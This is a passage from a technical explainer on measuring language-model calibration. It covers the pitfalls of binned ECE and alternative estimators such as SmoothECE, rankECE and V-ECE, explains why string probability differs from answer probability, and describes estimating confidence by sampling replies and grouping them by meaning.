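The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0, even though every answer's confidence is off by 15 percentage points. A company that sends out only answers with a confidence of at least 0.85 would be choosing the less accurate half.

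Splitting the bin at 0.85 would reveal the problem here, but no fixed set of bins can reveal every such problem. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that if a model's confidences cover the whole range from 0 to 1, then for any choice of bins there is some distribution of questions and verdicts with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In their construction, the model is underconfident on half of each bin and overconfident on the other half.

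Such a neat pattern is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation may be common. Kumar and colleagues measured an image classifier whose confidences they had already corrected. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. A rise like this doesn't prove cancellation by itself, because sampling noise also grows with the number of bins.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that improvements are hard to interpret because a lower ECE may only mean that more errors cancel. They ranked correction methods for one image classifier using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. The rankings were clearly more consistent with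 equal-count bins, but the number of bins still often changed the order.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both problems into one formula. With B equal-width bins and n answers, the expected distance between the ECE and the true error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

Here L limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence, and is 1 for a calibrated model. The first term accounts for cancellation and falls as we add bins, while the second accounts for sampling noise and rises. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n, which gives the cube-root rule in the previous section.

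With L = 1 and 1,000 answers, 23 bins is the best choice, but the formula guarantees only that the ECE is within about 0.27 of the true value on average. That margin is larger than most of the calibration errors people want to measure, and halving it takes eight times as many answers. The formula describes the worst case, so the actual error is usually much smaller. This makes the formula a better guide to how the number of bins should grow with the number of answers than to how many bins to use.

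### When confidences pile up on a few values

Language models that write out their confidence mostly use a few round numbers. If a model only gives 0.9 or 0.95, at least eight of ten equal-width bins are empty, so a paper that reports using ten bins may have answers in only one or two of them.

When a confidence falls exactly on the boundary between two bins, its bin depends on which edge each bin includes. Kumar and colleagues and Futami and Fujisawa include the upper edge, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) includes the lower edge. In an invented example of how much this can matter, a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidences and gets 95 right at 0.85, 80 right at 0.90 and 80 right at 0.95.

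- If bins include their upper edge, the answers at 0.85 and 0.90 share a bin. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.875, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.05.
- If bins include their lower edge, the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin instead. Both groups are overconfident, nothing cancels, and the ECE is 0.117.

Rounding in standard floating-point arithmetic can have the same effect. For example, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.7, so a program that computes its bin edges by multiplying may put a confidence of 0.7 in the bin below the intended one.

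Equal-count bins don't solve the problem, because they have to split answers with the same confidence arbitrarily, which adds noise. Suppose 400 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the model is calibrated. In one bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 0.009 by chance. In four bins of 100, the average gap is 0.017, about twice as large, even though all the answers have the same confidence.

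Giving each value its own bin, as suggested earlier, avoids these problems. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) recommends this for predictors with few possible values, such as Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. Each bin then contains only one confidence, so errors at different confidences can't cancel. Apart from values with only a handful of answers, which we can merge with their neighbours, the only remaining problem is sampling noise. In this respect, round numbers are easier to evaluate than continuous probabilities.

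### Why no estimator works for every model

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem showing that no method can remove both errors when confidences vary continuously. The theorem is about the squared calibration error, which is the average squared gap at each exact confidence. If a model's confidences can take any value in some interval around a number c, then for any estimator, however many answers it uses, there are cases where its average result is wrong by c(1 − c)/2 or very nearly that. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125.

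To see why, suppose two models give confidences that are all extremely close to 0.5 but never repeat. Each of the first model's answers has a 50% chance of being right, so its calibration error is practically 0. The second model is always right at half of the exact confidence values and always wrong at the other half, in no pattern. Its confidence therefore differs from its accuracy by about 0.5 at every value, and its squared calibration error is about 0.25.

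A test can't distinguish the two models, because with either one, each exact confidence value appears only once and the answers are marked right half the time. Any estimator must therefore give the same result on average for both, and that result is at least 0.125 away from the true calibration error of one of them. Testing more answers doesn't help, because every new answer has a new confidence value.

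The theorem shows that every estimate of calibration error for continuous confidences depends on an assumption, usually that accuracy changes gradually as confidence changes. This assumption is reasonable, since nobody expects a real model to be always right at a confidence of 0.5001 and always wrong at 0.5002. But the data can't confirm it at a scale finer than the spacing between the answers' confidences.

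### Debiased ECE

The simplest remedy is to estimate how much of the error comes from chance and subtract it. For the squared version, Kumar and colleagues use a correction from meteorology, which replaces each bin's squared gap with

(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1)

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the bin's accuracy. For our 100 answers, subtracting it lowers the squared error from 0.0180 to 0.0091, so about half of the squared error was noise. The square root falls from 0.134 to 0.096.

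Absolute gaps have no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues simulate the correction. They redraw each bin's accuracy many times from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy and compute the ECE each time. They then subtract from the original ECE the amount by which the simulated average exceeds it. For our table this excess is about 0.013, which gives a debiased ECE of 0.117. Most of the correction comes from the two smallest bins, because the gaps in the others are so large that chance hardly inflates them.

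On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories, the debiased ECE was much closer to the value from the full set of 47,000 images than the plain ECE was, especially with small samples or 100 bins. That reference value used the same bins, so the experiment tested only the removal of noise. Debiasing does not correct for cancellation, so the debiased error is still about 0 in the example with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88. The simulated correction is also too small for a well-calibrated model, because it takes the observed gaps as the true ones before adding more noise to them.

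### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces bins with a weighted average. It takes the difference between verdict and confidence for each answer. At every point t between 0 and 1 it averages these differences, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ around t. It then adds up the absolute values over all t:

smECE_σ = ∫ |average of K_σ(t, c) × (y − c)| dt

where c is an answer's confidence, y is its verdict and K_σ is the bell curve, adjusted so that no weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

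Widening the smoothing curve never increases the measured error. The error equals the curve's width, or bandwidth, at exactly one value, and SmoothECE is that value. A SmoothECE of 0.05 means that the error is 0.05 when averaged over a width of 0.05. Nakkiran and colleagues chose a bandwidth by hand in their study of language models, but SmoothECE makes that choice unnecessary.

SmoothECE avoids the impossibility theorem by tracking a slightly different quantity, the distance to calibration d, which is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE always lies between d/2 and 2√d. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, changing every confidence to 0.85 would make the model perfectly calibrated, so d is at most 0.03. SmoothECE is about 0.06, although the true calibration error is 0.15.

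Whether 0.06 or 0.15 describes the confidences better depends on their use. They are close to calibrated ones, but a company with a threshold of 0.85 would still send out the wrong answers. SmoothECE also bounds the distance from calibration only loosely, since a SmoothECE of 0.10 is compatible with any distance from 0.0025 to 0.20.

### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE compares each answer with its nearest neighbour. Sort the n answers by confidence, subtract each confidence from its verdict, and multiply each difference by the next one:

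rankECE = (1/n) × sum from i = 1 to n − 1 of (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

Suppose two neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence c and accuracy a. For each answer, the verdict minus the confidence averages a − c. The two verdicts are independent, so the product of these differences averages (a − c)², the squared gap. Squaring a single bin's measured gap would also square its noise, which inflates the result on average. In the product of two answers' differences, the noise averages to zero, so a calibrated model scores 0 on average. A single result can be negative. For example, confidences of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 with only the third answer wrong give −0.064.

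On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and the shortfall is small if accuracy doesn't rise and fall too often as confidence increases. It works well on the example with 0.82 and 0.88, where it averages about 0.0225, the square of 0.15. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four sentiment classifiers with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. RankECE was closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews, while ten bins worked well for only two of the four models. The binned estimates had no correction for noise, so the comparison doesn't show that rankECE beats a debiased binned estimate.

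However, rankECE gives a noisier result. For a calibrated model with 1,000 answers near a confidence of 0.8, its large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of 0.005. Because rankECE measures squared gaps, that corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points. If all 1,000 answers were overconfident by 4 points, rankECE would probably not detect this, but comparing mean confidence with accuracy would.

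When many answers have the same confidence, their order is arbitrary, so Chatterjee and Barber average over all possible orders. Algebraically, the result is almost exactly the debiased squared error with one bin per confidence value, which makes the two methods practically the same for round-number confidences.

### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from the idea that a model is miscalibrated if we can improve its confidences knowing nothing but the confidences themselves. Their method divides the answers into five parts. It fits a correction on four of them, and uses the fifth to check whether the correction points in the right direction:

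V-ECE = average over held-out answers of s × (y − c)

Here s is +1 if the correction raises the confidence, −1 if it lowers it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. The final score is the average of five results, one with each part held out.

If the correction always moves the confidence in the right direction, by any amount, this average equals the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, a correction that raises the first and lowers the second gives 0.15. One that raises both gives 0, because the loss on the second group offsets the gain on the first. A bad correction can only lower the expected score, so V-ECE is on average a lower bound on the true error. The lower bound requires held-out answers, because a correction tested on the answers used to fit it would pick up their noise.

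Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers. They kept each classifier's real confidences but drew new verdicts from a fitted model, so they knew the true calibration error. Ordinary ECE measures the absolute error, and a variant of V-ECE with a simpler correction estimated this most accurately. Default V-ECE was statistically tied with several other estimators, including plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins. For the squared error, default V-ECE was the most accurate on average, and it was significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator.

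The methods differed more in whether their estimates were too high or too low. Most estimators that use the same answers for fitting and testing overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute error and 37% for squared error.

These classifiers worked on tables of data, and half of them had a true error below about 0.012, so the results may not carry over to a language model with an error of 0.10. V-ECE also needs enough answers to fit a correction. It is still useful alongside equal-count ECE, because equal-count ECE tends to be too high and V-ECE too low. If the two scores are close, neither bias is likely to be large.

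### Checking an ECE

Anyone with the list of confidences and verdicts can check a score in a few minutes.

The first check is to compute the ECE with 5, 10, 15 and 20 bins, using both equal-width and equal-count bins. If the confidences are round numbers, some can fall exactly on a bin edge, so the check also includes computing the ECE with those values in the lower bin and again with them in the upper bin. If the ranking of two models changes between any of these settings, the data don't support a ranking.

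The bootstrap estimates how much the ECE would vary with a different set of questions. Each round draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test, and then recomputes the ECE. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. If the test has several answers to each question, they should be drawn together, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

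This interval has the same upward bias as ECE, and resampling adds to it. For our table, the bootstrap results would average about 0.14 rather than 0.130. The interval will almost never include 0, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so it can't show whether a model is miscalibrated. Bootstrapping is more useful for comparing two models, where each resample uses the same questions for both and we record the difference between their ECEs.

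To test for miscalibration, simulate a calibrated model with the same confidences:

```
observed = ECE(conf, right)
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each answer i:
        fake[i] = 1 with probability conf[i], otherwise 0
    record ECE(conf, fake)
compare observed with the recorded values
```

This is a simple case of the consistency resampling Lane describes, which draws new verdicts from an assumed relationship between confidence and accuracy. For the 100 answers in our table, the simulated ECEs average about 0.055 and roughly 95% of them are below 0.09, so the observed 0.130 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lane notes that any real model will fail with enough test answers, so the size of the excess matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

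Repeating the simulation for each number of bins also helps to separate noise from cancellation. If the observed ECE rises with more bins by about as much as the simulated ECE, noise can explain the rise. If it rises clearly more, errors in opposite directions were probably canceling out within the wider bins.

Finally, it helps to show on the reliability diagram the number of answers in each bin and the range where a calibrated model's accuracy would usually fall. In our table, the top bin has 40 answers and an accuracy of 0.80. A calibrated model would average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the overconfidence is real. The lowest bin has 10 answers, with an accuracy of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.55. This apparent underconfidence amounts to half an answer and is well within the standard deviation of 0.16.

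## Why the probability of a string is not the probability of an answer

The calculations so far started from a list of confidences. For a multiple-choice question, each confidence is the rescaled probability of a letter. When a model answers in its own words, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the text it wrote. This is easy to compute, but it is the probability of only one wording, and most answers can be worded in several ways.

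### The probability of one exact wording

Suppose we ask a model where the physicist Richard Feynman took his first degree. The right answer is MIT. Feynman then went to Princeton for a doctorate, so Princeton is a likely mistake. The string probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, and the probability that the model then stops:

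P(string) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | earlier tokens) × P(end | all n tokens)

Programs usually add the logarithms of these factors, because a long product can become too small for a computer to represent.

If the model starts its reply with "MIT" with probability 0.40 and then stops with probability 0.95, the string "MIT" has probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. The other 0.02 belongs to longer replies that start the same way, such as "MIT or Princeton". Leaving out the probability of stopping would count those replies as "MIT" too.

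The mistake is worse with numbers. If "20" consists of the tokens "2" and "0", every reply of "20" also counts towards the probability of "2", and the two probabilities can add up to more than 1. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which describes software for testing models on additions, avoids this by ending each candidate answer with a newline. *JET* (2026) also compares candidate answers by their probabilities, but leaves out the token that ends the reply.

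Each factor is at most 1, so a longer string can't be more probable than its own beginning. How much probability it loses depends on how predictable the extra tokens are. A model might start with "Massachusetts" with probability 0.25. The rest of the name and the end of the reply are then almost certain, say 0.96 together, so the full name has a probability of 0.24. Whole sentences lose far more because their wording could have differed at many points. A reply of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a string probability of only 0.12, even if every likely reply names the same university. We therefore can't tell from a low string probability alone whether it comes from doubt about the fact or from freedom in the phrasing.

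### Dividing by length

A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, uses this formula for an answer of n tokens:

length-normalized score = P(string)^(1/n) = exp(average of ln P(token))

The next table applies it to invented probabilities for the Feynman question. The token counts include the end token and assume that "Massachusetts" takes two tokens.

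| Reply | Tokens | String probability | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 6 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 7 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| M.I.T. | 5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Princeton | 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Princeton University | 3 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | | 0.04 | |

The model can give only one of these replies at a time, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the six length-normalized scores add up to 3.43. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) makes the same point about the sum over all strings and calls length normalization a heuristic. According to the toolkit's manual, an average per token "is not the probability of any event".

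The score measures how predictable the typical token is. "Princeton" and "Princeton University" both get 0.39, although the model produces "Princeton" two and a half times as often as "Princeton University". The full name of MIT gets the highest score in the table because most of its tokens are highly predictable given the first.

We can still compute an ECE using the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, since ECE can be calculated from any scores between 0 and 1, and the result may be low on some test sets. But the argument that training pushes token probabilities towards real frequencies doesn't apply to their geometric mean. A low ECE on one test set with one style of reply therefore might not hold if either changed.

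When the possible answers come from a list, we can rescale their string probabilities as we did for the option letters. The results are probabilities conditional on the reply being one of the listed strings, so they depend heavily on the list. With "MIT" and "Princeton" as the only candidates, "MIT" gets 0.38/0.53, or 0.72. Adding "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as a third candidate lowers this to 0.49, even though it means the same thing as "MIT".

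*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tests a variant that rescales probabilities at every token. At each step, it considers only the tokens that continue some listed answer and makes their probabilities add up to 1. It then multiplies the rescaled probabilities of each answer's tokens. Once only one candidate remains possible, its remaining tokens get probability 1, so a long name is not penalized for its length. This solves the length problem for listed answers, but each candidate still has only one wording.

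### What the choice does to the calibration error

The first four replies in the table all mean MIT. Their probabilities add up to 0.75, against 0.21 for Princeton.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with this pattern, and the model's top answer is right on 75 of them. If we use the probability of the top string as the confidence, every answer has a confidence of 0.38 and the ECE is 0.75 − 0.38 = 0.37. If we use the total probability of the answer's wordings, the confidence is 0.75 and the ECE is 0. The model therefore looks badly underconfident by string and perfectly calibrated by answer, even though the replies and verdicts are the same. If only 38 of the answers were right, the ECE would be 0 by string and 0.37 by answer, this time because of overconfidence.

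A string can never be more probable than the answer it expresses, so string probability can only underestimate the answer's probability. No single factor corrects this, because the size of the error depends on how many common wordings the answer has. A year has few and a university has many, so a model that is equally likely to name the right year and the right university can have twice the string probability for the year. This also distorts AUROC and selective accuracy, which depend on the order of the confidences. A prompt that asks for an abbreviation could also double the string probability by moving the whole 0.75 onto "MIT", even though the model names the same university as often as before.

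String probability is useful for predicting an exact text. If the answer key contained "MIT" for 38 of the 100 questions and other wordings or other universities for the rest, a confidence of 0.38 would be perfectly calibrated, provided we accepted only exact matches. The error of 0.37 appears because we grade answers by their meaning but use the probability of a single wording as the confidence.

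The most probable string can also differ from the most probable answer. Suppose we ask a model which city was the capital of British India in 1900, and it assigns probabilities of 0.35 to "Delhi", 0.30 to "Calcutta" and 0.25 to "Kolkata". "Delhi" is the most probable string, but it is wrong, and the most probable answer is Calcutta, whose old and new names have a combined probability of 0.55.

In this case, choosing the top string instead of the top answer affects accuracy, and ECE may not show the difference. Suppose 100 questions have this pattern, and the answer with two names is right on 55 of them and the answer with one name on 35. Confidence and accuracy are both 0.35 if we take the top string, and both 0.55 if we take the top answer. The ECE is 0 either way, but the first method gets 20 fewer questions right.

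### Answer probability

We can now define the quantity we want. The answer probability is the sum of the string probabilities over the answer class, the set of all strings that count as the same answer:

P(answer) = sum of P(string) over all strings in the answer class

Nakkiran and colleagues use this definition, with a grouping function that assigns each string to a class. The model's answer is the class with the largest total probability, and its confidence is that total. Both depend on the grouping function, the prompt and the settings for choosing tokens. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore hold the prompt and settings fixed in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They also stress that answer probability is a measure of agreement. A model can have an answer probability of 1 and be wrong every time, so we have to measure whether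 answer probabilities match accuracy.

We can't compute the sum by listing every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish with negligible probability, but too many sensible ones remain to list. A sentence with 20 places where either of two words would do has over a million versions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) refers to the "exponentially many ways" of describing a fact. We would also have to decide whether each string belongs to the class. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that we rarely know every member of a class, even for short answers.

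Even a partial list of strings puts limits on the probability of an answer. If we have looked up only "MIT", "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "Princeton", the answer probability of MIT is at least 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 and at most 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. For one-word answers, a few more strings might narrow this range enough. This doesn't work for full sentences, because each string is so improbable that the limits stay close to 0 and 1. The practical alternative is to sample replies from the model and count how many fall into each class.

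Before that became the usual approach, researchers tried to repair string scores directly.

### Adding up paraphrases

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* came closest to the definition above. Its method reworded each option in a multiple-choice question by translating it into German and back. Ten translations in each direction gave up to 100 candidate wordings, and the main experiments used the five most frequent. The method then added up the string probabilities of each option's wordings and rescaled the totals across the options.

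In one question, the options for describing someone who has practised for a driving test for months are "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The correct option, "devoted", has a probability of 0.04, but its paraphrase "dedicated" has 0.94. The paper also lists "dedication" at 0.39 and "commitment" at 0.11. These four figures illustrate how strongly the wording matters, but they add up to 1.48, so they can't all be shares of one distribution over replies.

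The tests used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE with paraphrases | Accuracy before | Accuracy with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Harder multiple choice | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| Answer is a phrase in a passage | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.401 | 0.393 |

Paraphrasing improved calibration on the multiple-choice questions, clearly so on the harder ones, but accuracy fell slightly everywhere. Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that flattens all the probabilities by one fixed amount chosen on other data, worked better. It lowered the ECE on the harder questions from 0.144 to 0.075, nearly halving it without any change to the wording. With an 11-billion-parameter version of the model, paraphrasing still helped on the harder questions (0.107 to 0.092) but not on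 the others (0.034 to 0.035).

These ECEs include every option, right or wrong, so they aren't comparable with scores for the chosen answer alone. The paraphrases are also only roughly equivalent, since "commitment", for example, doesn't describe a person. The sum also leaves out any wording that translation misses.

The study left out questions with free-form answers, where paraphrases matter most, because the researchers found it hard to judge generated answers automatically. A paraphrase of the correct answer is still correct, so grading requires a way to match meanings. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings would have improved the confidence estimate, but without a way to match meanings, the researchers had no reliable judgment of correctness to compare it with.

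### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible reply, including "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability it gives to "bathtub" is not available for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can end up with a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

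Their remedy was to divide out how common each wording is. The score for an option is

score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt)

where the neutral prompt has the same form as the end of the question but none of its content. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because". The logarithm of this ratio is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another.

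Suppose "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral prompt, while "U.S. of A." has 0.001 and 0.00002. After the question, "Canada" is 20 times as probable as "U.S. of A.", but that is only double its probability after the neutral prompt. The probability of "U.S. of A." is 50 times higher after the question than after the neutral prompt, so the correct answer has the higher PMI score.

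Holtzman and colleagues compared the PMI score with string probability and length-normalized probability on 16 tests, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The PMI score was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. But on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation of a passage, it reached only 54%, against 77% for length normalization.

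Length normalization also works, even though its scores aren't probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it works partly for the same reason as PMI. Tokens are pieces of text that occur about equally often, so the number of tokens in a string roughly indicates how rare the string is, and dividing by length partly corrects for that rarity.

To show that competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed the questions in a test of cause and effect. The original questions compared "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as endings to "The bar closed because". The reversed questions compared how likely each made the ending "the bar closed". Every option then leads to the same string, so wordings can't compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the string about 55 times less likely in the original direction but made almost no difference in the reversed direction.

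The overall results are less convincing. If competition explained PMI's advantage, reversing the questions should have raised the accuracy of plain string probability to about that of PMI. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. For the largest GPT-3, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the PMI score reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions. They may be right, but other explanations are possible.

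### More probability on the options, but not always more right answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues set out to measure the competition between wordings. They add up the string probabilities of the listed options and subtract the sum from one. The remainder is the most probability that other wordings of those options can have. If it is smaller than the most probable option's lead over the second, competition can't have changed the model's choice.

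Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of "puddle", that answer would total only 0.45, which is less than 0.55. In the Calcutta example, where the options are "Calcutta" and "Delhi", the other strings total 0.35 and "Delhi" leads by only 0.05. The test therefore doesn't guarantee that "Delhi" is the right choice, and choosing it is in fact wrong.

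The simplest way to reduce the probability that falls outside the answer options is to show the model the options. On MMLU questions, the six models in the study put almost no probability on the exact options when they hadn't seen them. When they had seen the options, even without the question, they put 67% of their probability on them on average. For models trained to follow instructions, with two worked examples in the prompt, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the models' choices on any of the three data sets.

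For some models, removing competition lowered accuracy, which suggests that competition had not been holding it down. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on the options. On MMLU, the rank correlation across prompts between accuracy and the probability on the options was −0.84 for both. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which are instruction-trained. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the base models did best with a bare question because it most resembles the text they were trained to predict.

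They also tested the PMI score. It always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but when the prompt did list them, it usually lowered the two strongest models' accuracy. Their theoretical objection is that an option which answers many different questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, so its score is low even when it is correct.

Both studies measured accuracy, which depends only on which option comes first, whereas calibration also depends on the size of the number. In the example with 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, competition can't change the choice, but the answer probability of the whirlpool bath could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The PMI score may put the right option first, but a score of 50 can't be used as a confidence. Turning such scores into probabilities would mean adding them up over all possible strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider that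 far too much computation, and unreliable because models are poorly calibrated for very rare strings.

Showing the options helps calibration in one respect, because string probability and answer probability are almost the same when nearly all the probability is on the listed strings. Lettered questions therefore avoid the problem, but they test whether a model can choose between given answers, and a user who asks an open question doesn't supply any.

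### Confidence for generated answers in HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reported calibration for many models, including on tasks where the model writes its own answer, such as NaturalQuestions (real search queries) and NarrativeQA (questions about stories). It describes confidence as "the probabilities the model assigns to its prediction". Its formal definition covers classification, where the model assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across a fixed set of labels, and the confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

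A generated answer isn't chosen from a fixed set of labels, so this definition doesn't specify how to compute its confidence. HELM collects the log probabilities of the tokens in each reply, so it probably uses the reply's string probability as the confidence.

It is also unclear how HELM decides whether an answer is right when it computes ECE for these tasks. Its usual accuracy measure for them is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, but its formula for ECE counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference. If both the confidence and the verdict refer to exact strings, the score measures how well a model predicts the wording of the answer key. If the verdict is more lenient, the score has the same mismatch as the Feynman example. Either way, the score is not comparable with an ECE based on answer probability, so the HELM scores for lettered questions are safer to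 use.

### From strings to samples

These fixes date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are long out of date, such as T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Recent work on free-text answers, including Nakkiran et al. (2025) and Wang et al. (2026), samples several replies, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. This estimates the answer's probability without a list of wordings, and it works with commercial models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

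Another reason for the change is that some models reason in writing before they answer. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them. After one chain, the final "MIT" may be almost certain, even if half of the other chains would have ended in "Princeton".

String probabilities still work for short answers from a closed list, such as the sums in the addition toolkit. Some newer methods also use length-normalized scores. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses them in some of its confidence measures for groups of sampled replies, and *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses them so that long replies don't dominate its measure of variety.

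Adding up length-normalized scores can favor an answer just because it has more wordings. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5. One has a single wording, and the other has five wordings with a probability of 0.1 each. Every wording is two tokens long. The length-normalized scores are 0.71 for the single wording and 0.32 for each of the five, which add up to 1.58. After the totals are rescaled to sum to 1, the answer with five wordings has a confidence of 0.69 and the other 0.31, although the model gives both equally often.

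## Estimating answer probability by sampling and grouping

Sampling works the same way whether a reply is one word or a page of reasoning, because it only requires counting how often each answer comes up.

### The procedure

In the Feynman example, the model names MIT with probability 0.75 and Princeton with probability 0.21. Suppose we ask the question 50 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones:

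| Answer class | Replies | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | "MIT" (18), "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" (13), "the Massachusetts Institute of Technology" (4), "M.I.T." (2) | 37 | 0.74 |
| Princeton | "Princeton" (8), "Princeton University" (3) | 11 | 0.22 |
| Harvard | "Harvard" (1) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Columbia | "Columbia" (1) | 1 | 0.02 |

The largest class is MIT, so that is the model's answer, and its share of 0.74 is the confidence. The answer key also has MIT, so the verdict is 1. Repeating this for every question in a test gives the list of confidences and verdicts that ECE requires:

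```
for each question q:
    replies  = M independent replies to q
    classes  = answer class of each reply
    answer   = most frequent class
    conf[q]  = count of answer / M
    right[q] = 1 if answer matches the key, otherwise 0
return ECE(conf, right)
```

The confidence of 0.74 applies to the most frequent answer. If the insurance company instead sent each customer a single random reply, about a quarter of the replies to a question like this one would give a different answer, with a much lower probability. The answer in a random reply has an average probability of 0.75² + 0.21² plus a little for the rest, or about 0.61. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the general point that the measure of uncertainty should match the way a system picks its reply.

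### The grouping function

Nakkiran and colleagues give the procedure a formal definition. Let x be the prompt and z any string the model could produce. The grouping function B assigns each prompt and string to one of K classes, and the probability of class k is

π(k | x) = sum of P(z | x) over all strings z with B(x, z) = k

This is the answer probability from the previous section. The definition turns the language model and the grouping function together into an ordinary classifier, which takes a question and gives a probability for each of K classes, much as an image classifier does for its labels. The theory of calibration for classifiers then applies without changes. If k* is the most probable class and y is the reference answer, the model is calibrated with respect to B if, for every p,

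P(B(x, y) = k* | π(k* | x) = p) = p

The same function classifies the replies and the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model mostly replies "MIT", both fall into the same class and the answer counts as correct.

Calibration in this sense depends on the grouping function as well as the model. A function that keeps only the option letter gives the multiple-choice case. One that puts every string in its own class gives string probability, with a confidence of 0.38 for the Feynman question. A model might be calibrated when replies about a person's birthplace are grouped by country, but not when they are grouped by city.

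The definition covers only the most probable class, so a calibrated model's 0.21 for Princeton could still be inaccurate. Nakkiran and colleagues think that expecting a model to be calibrated for every class is too much to ask in general. With many classes, even estimating how well calibrated it is for all of them would take an impractical amount of computation.

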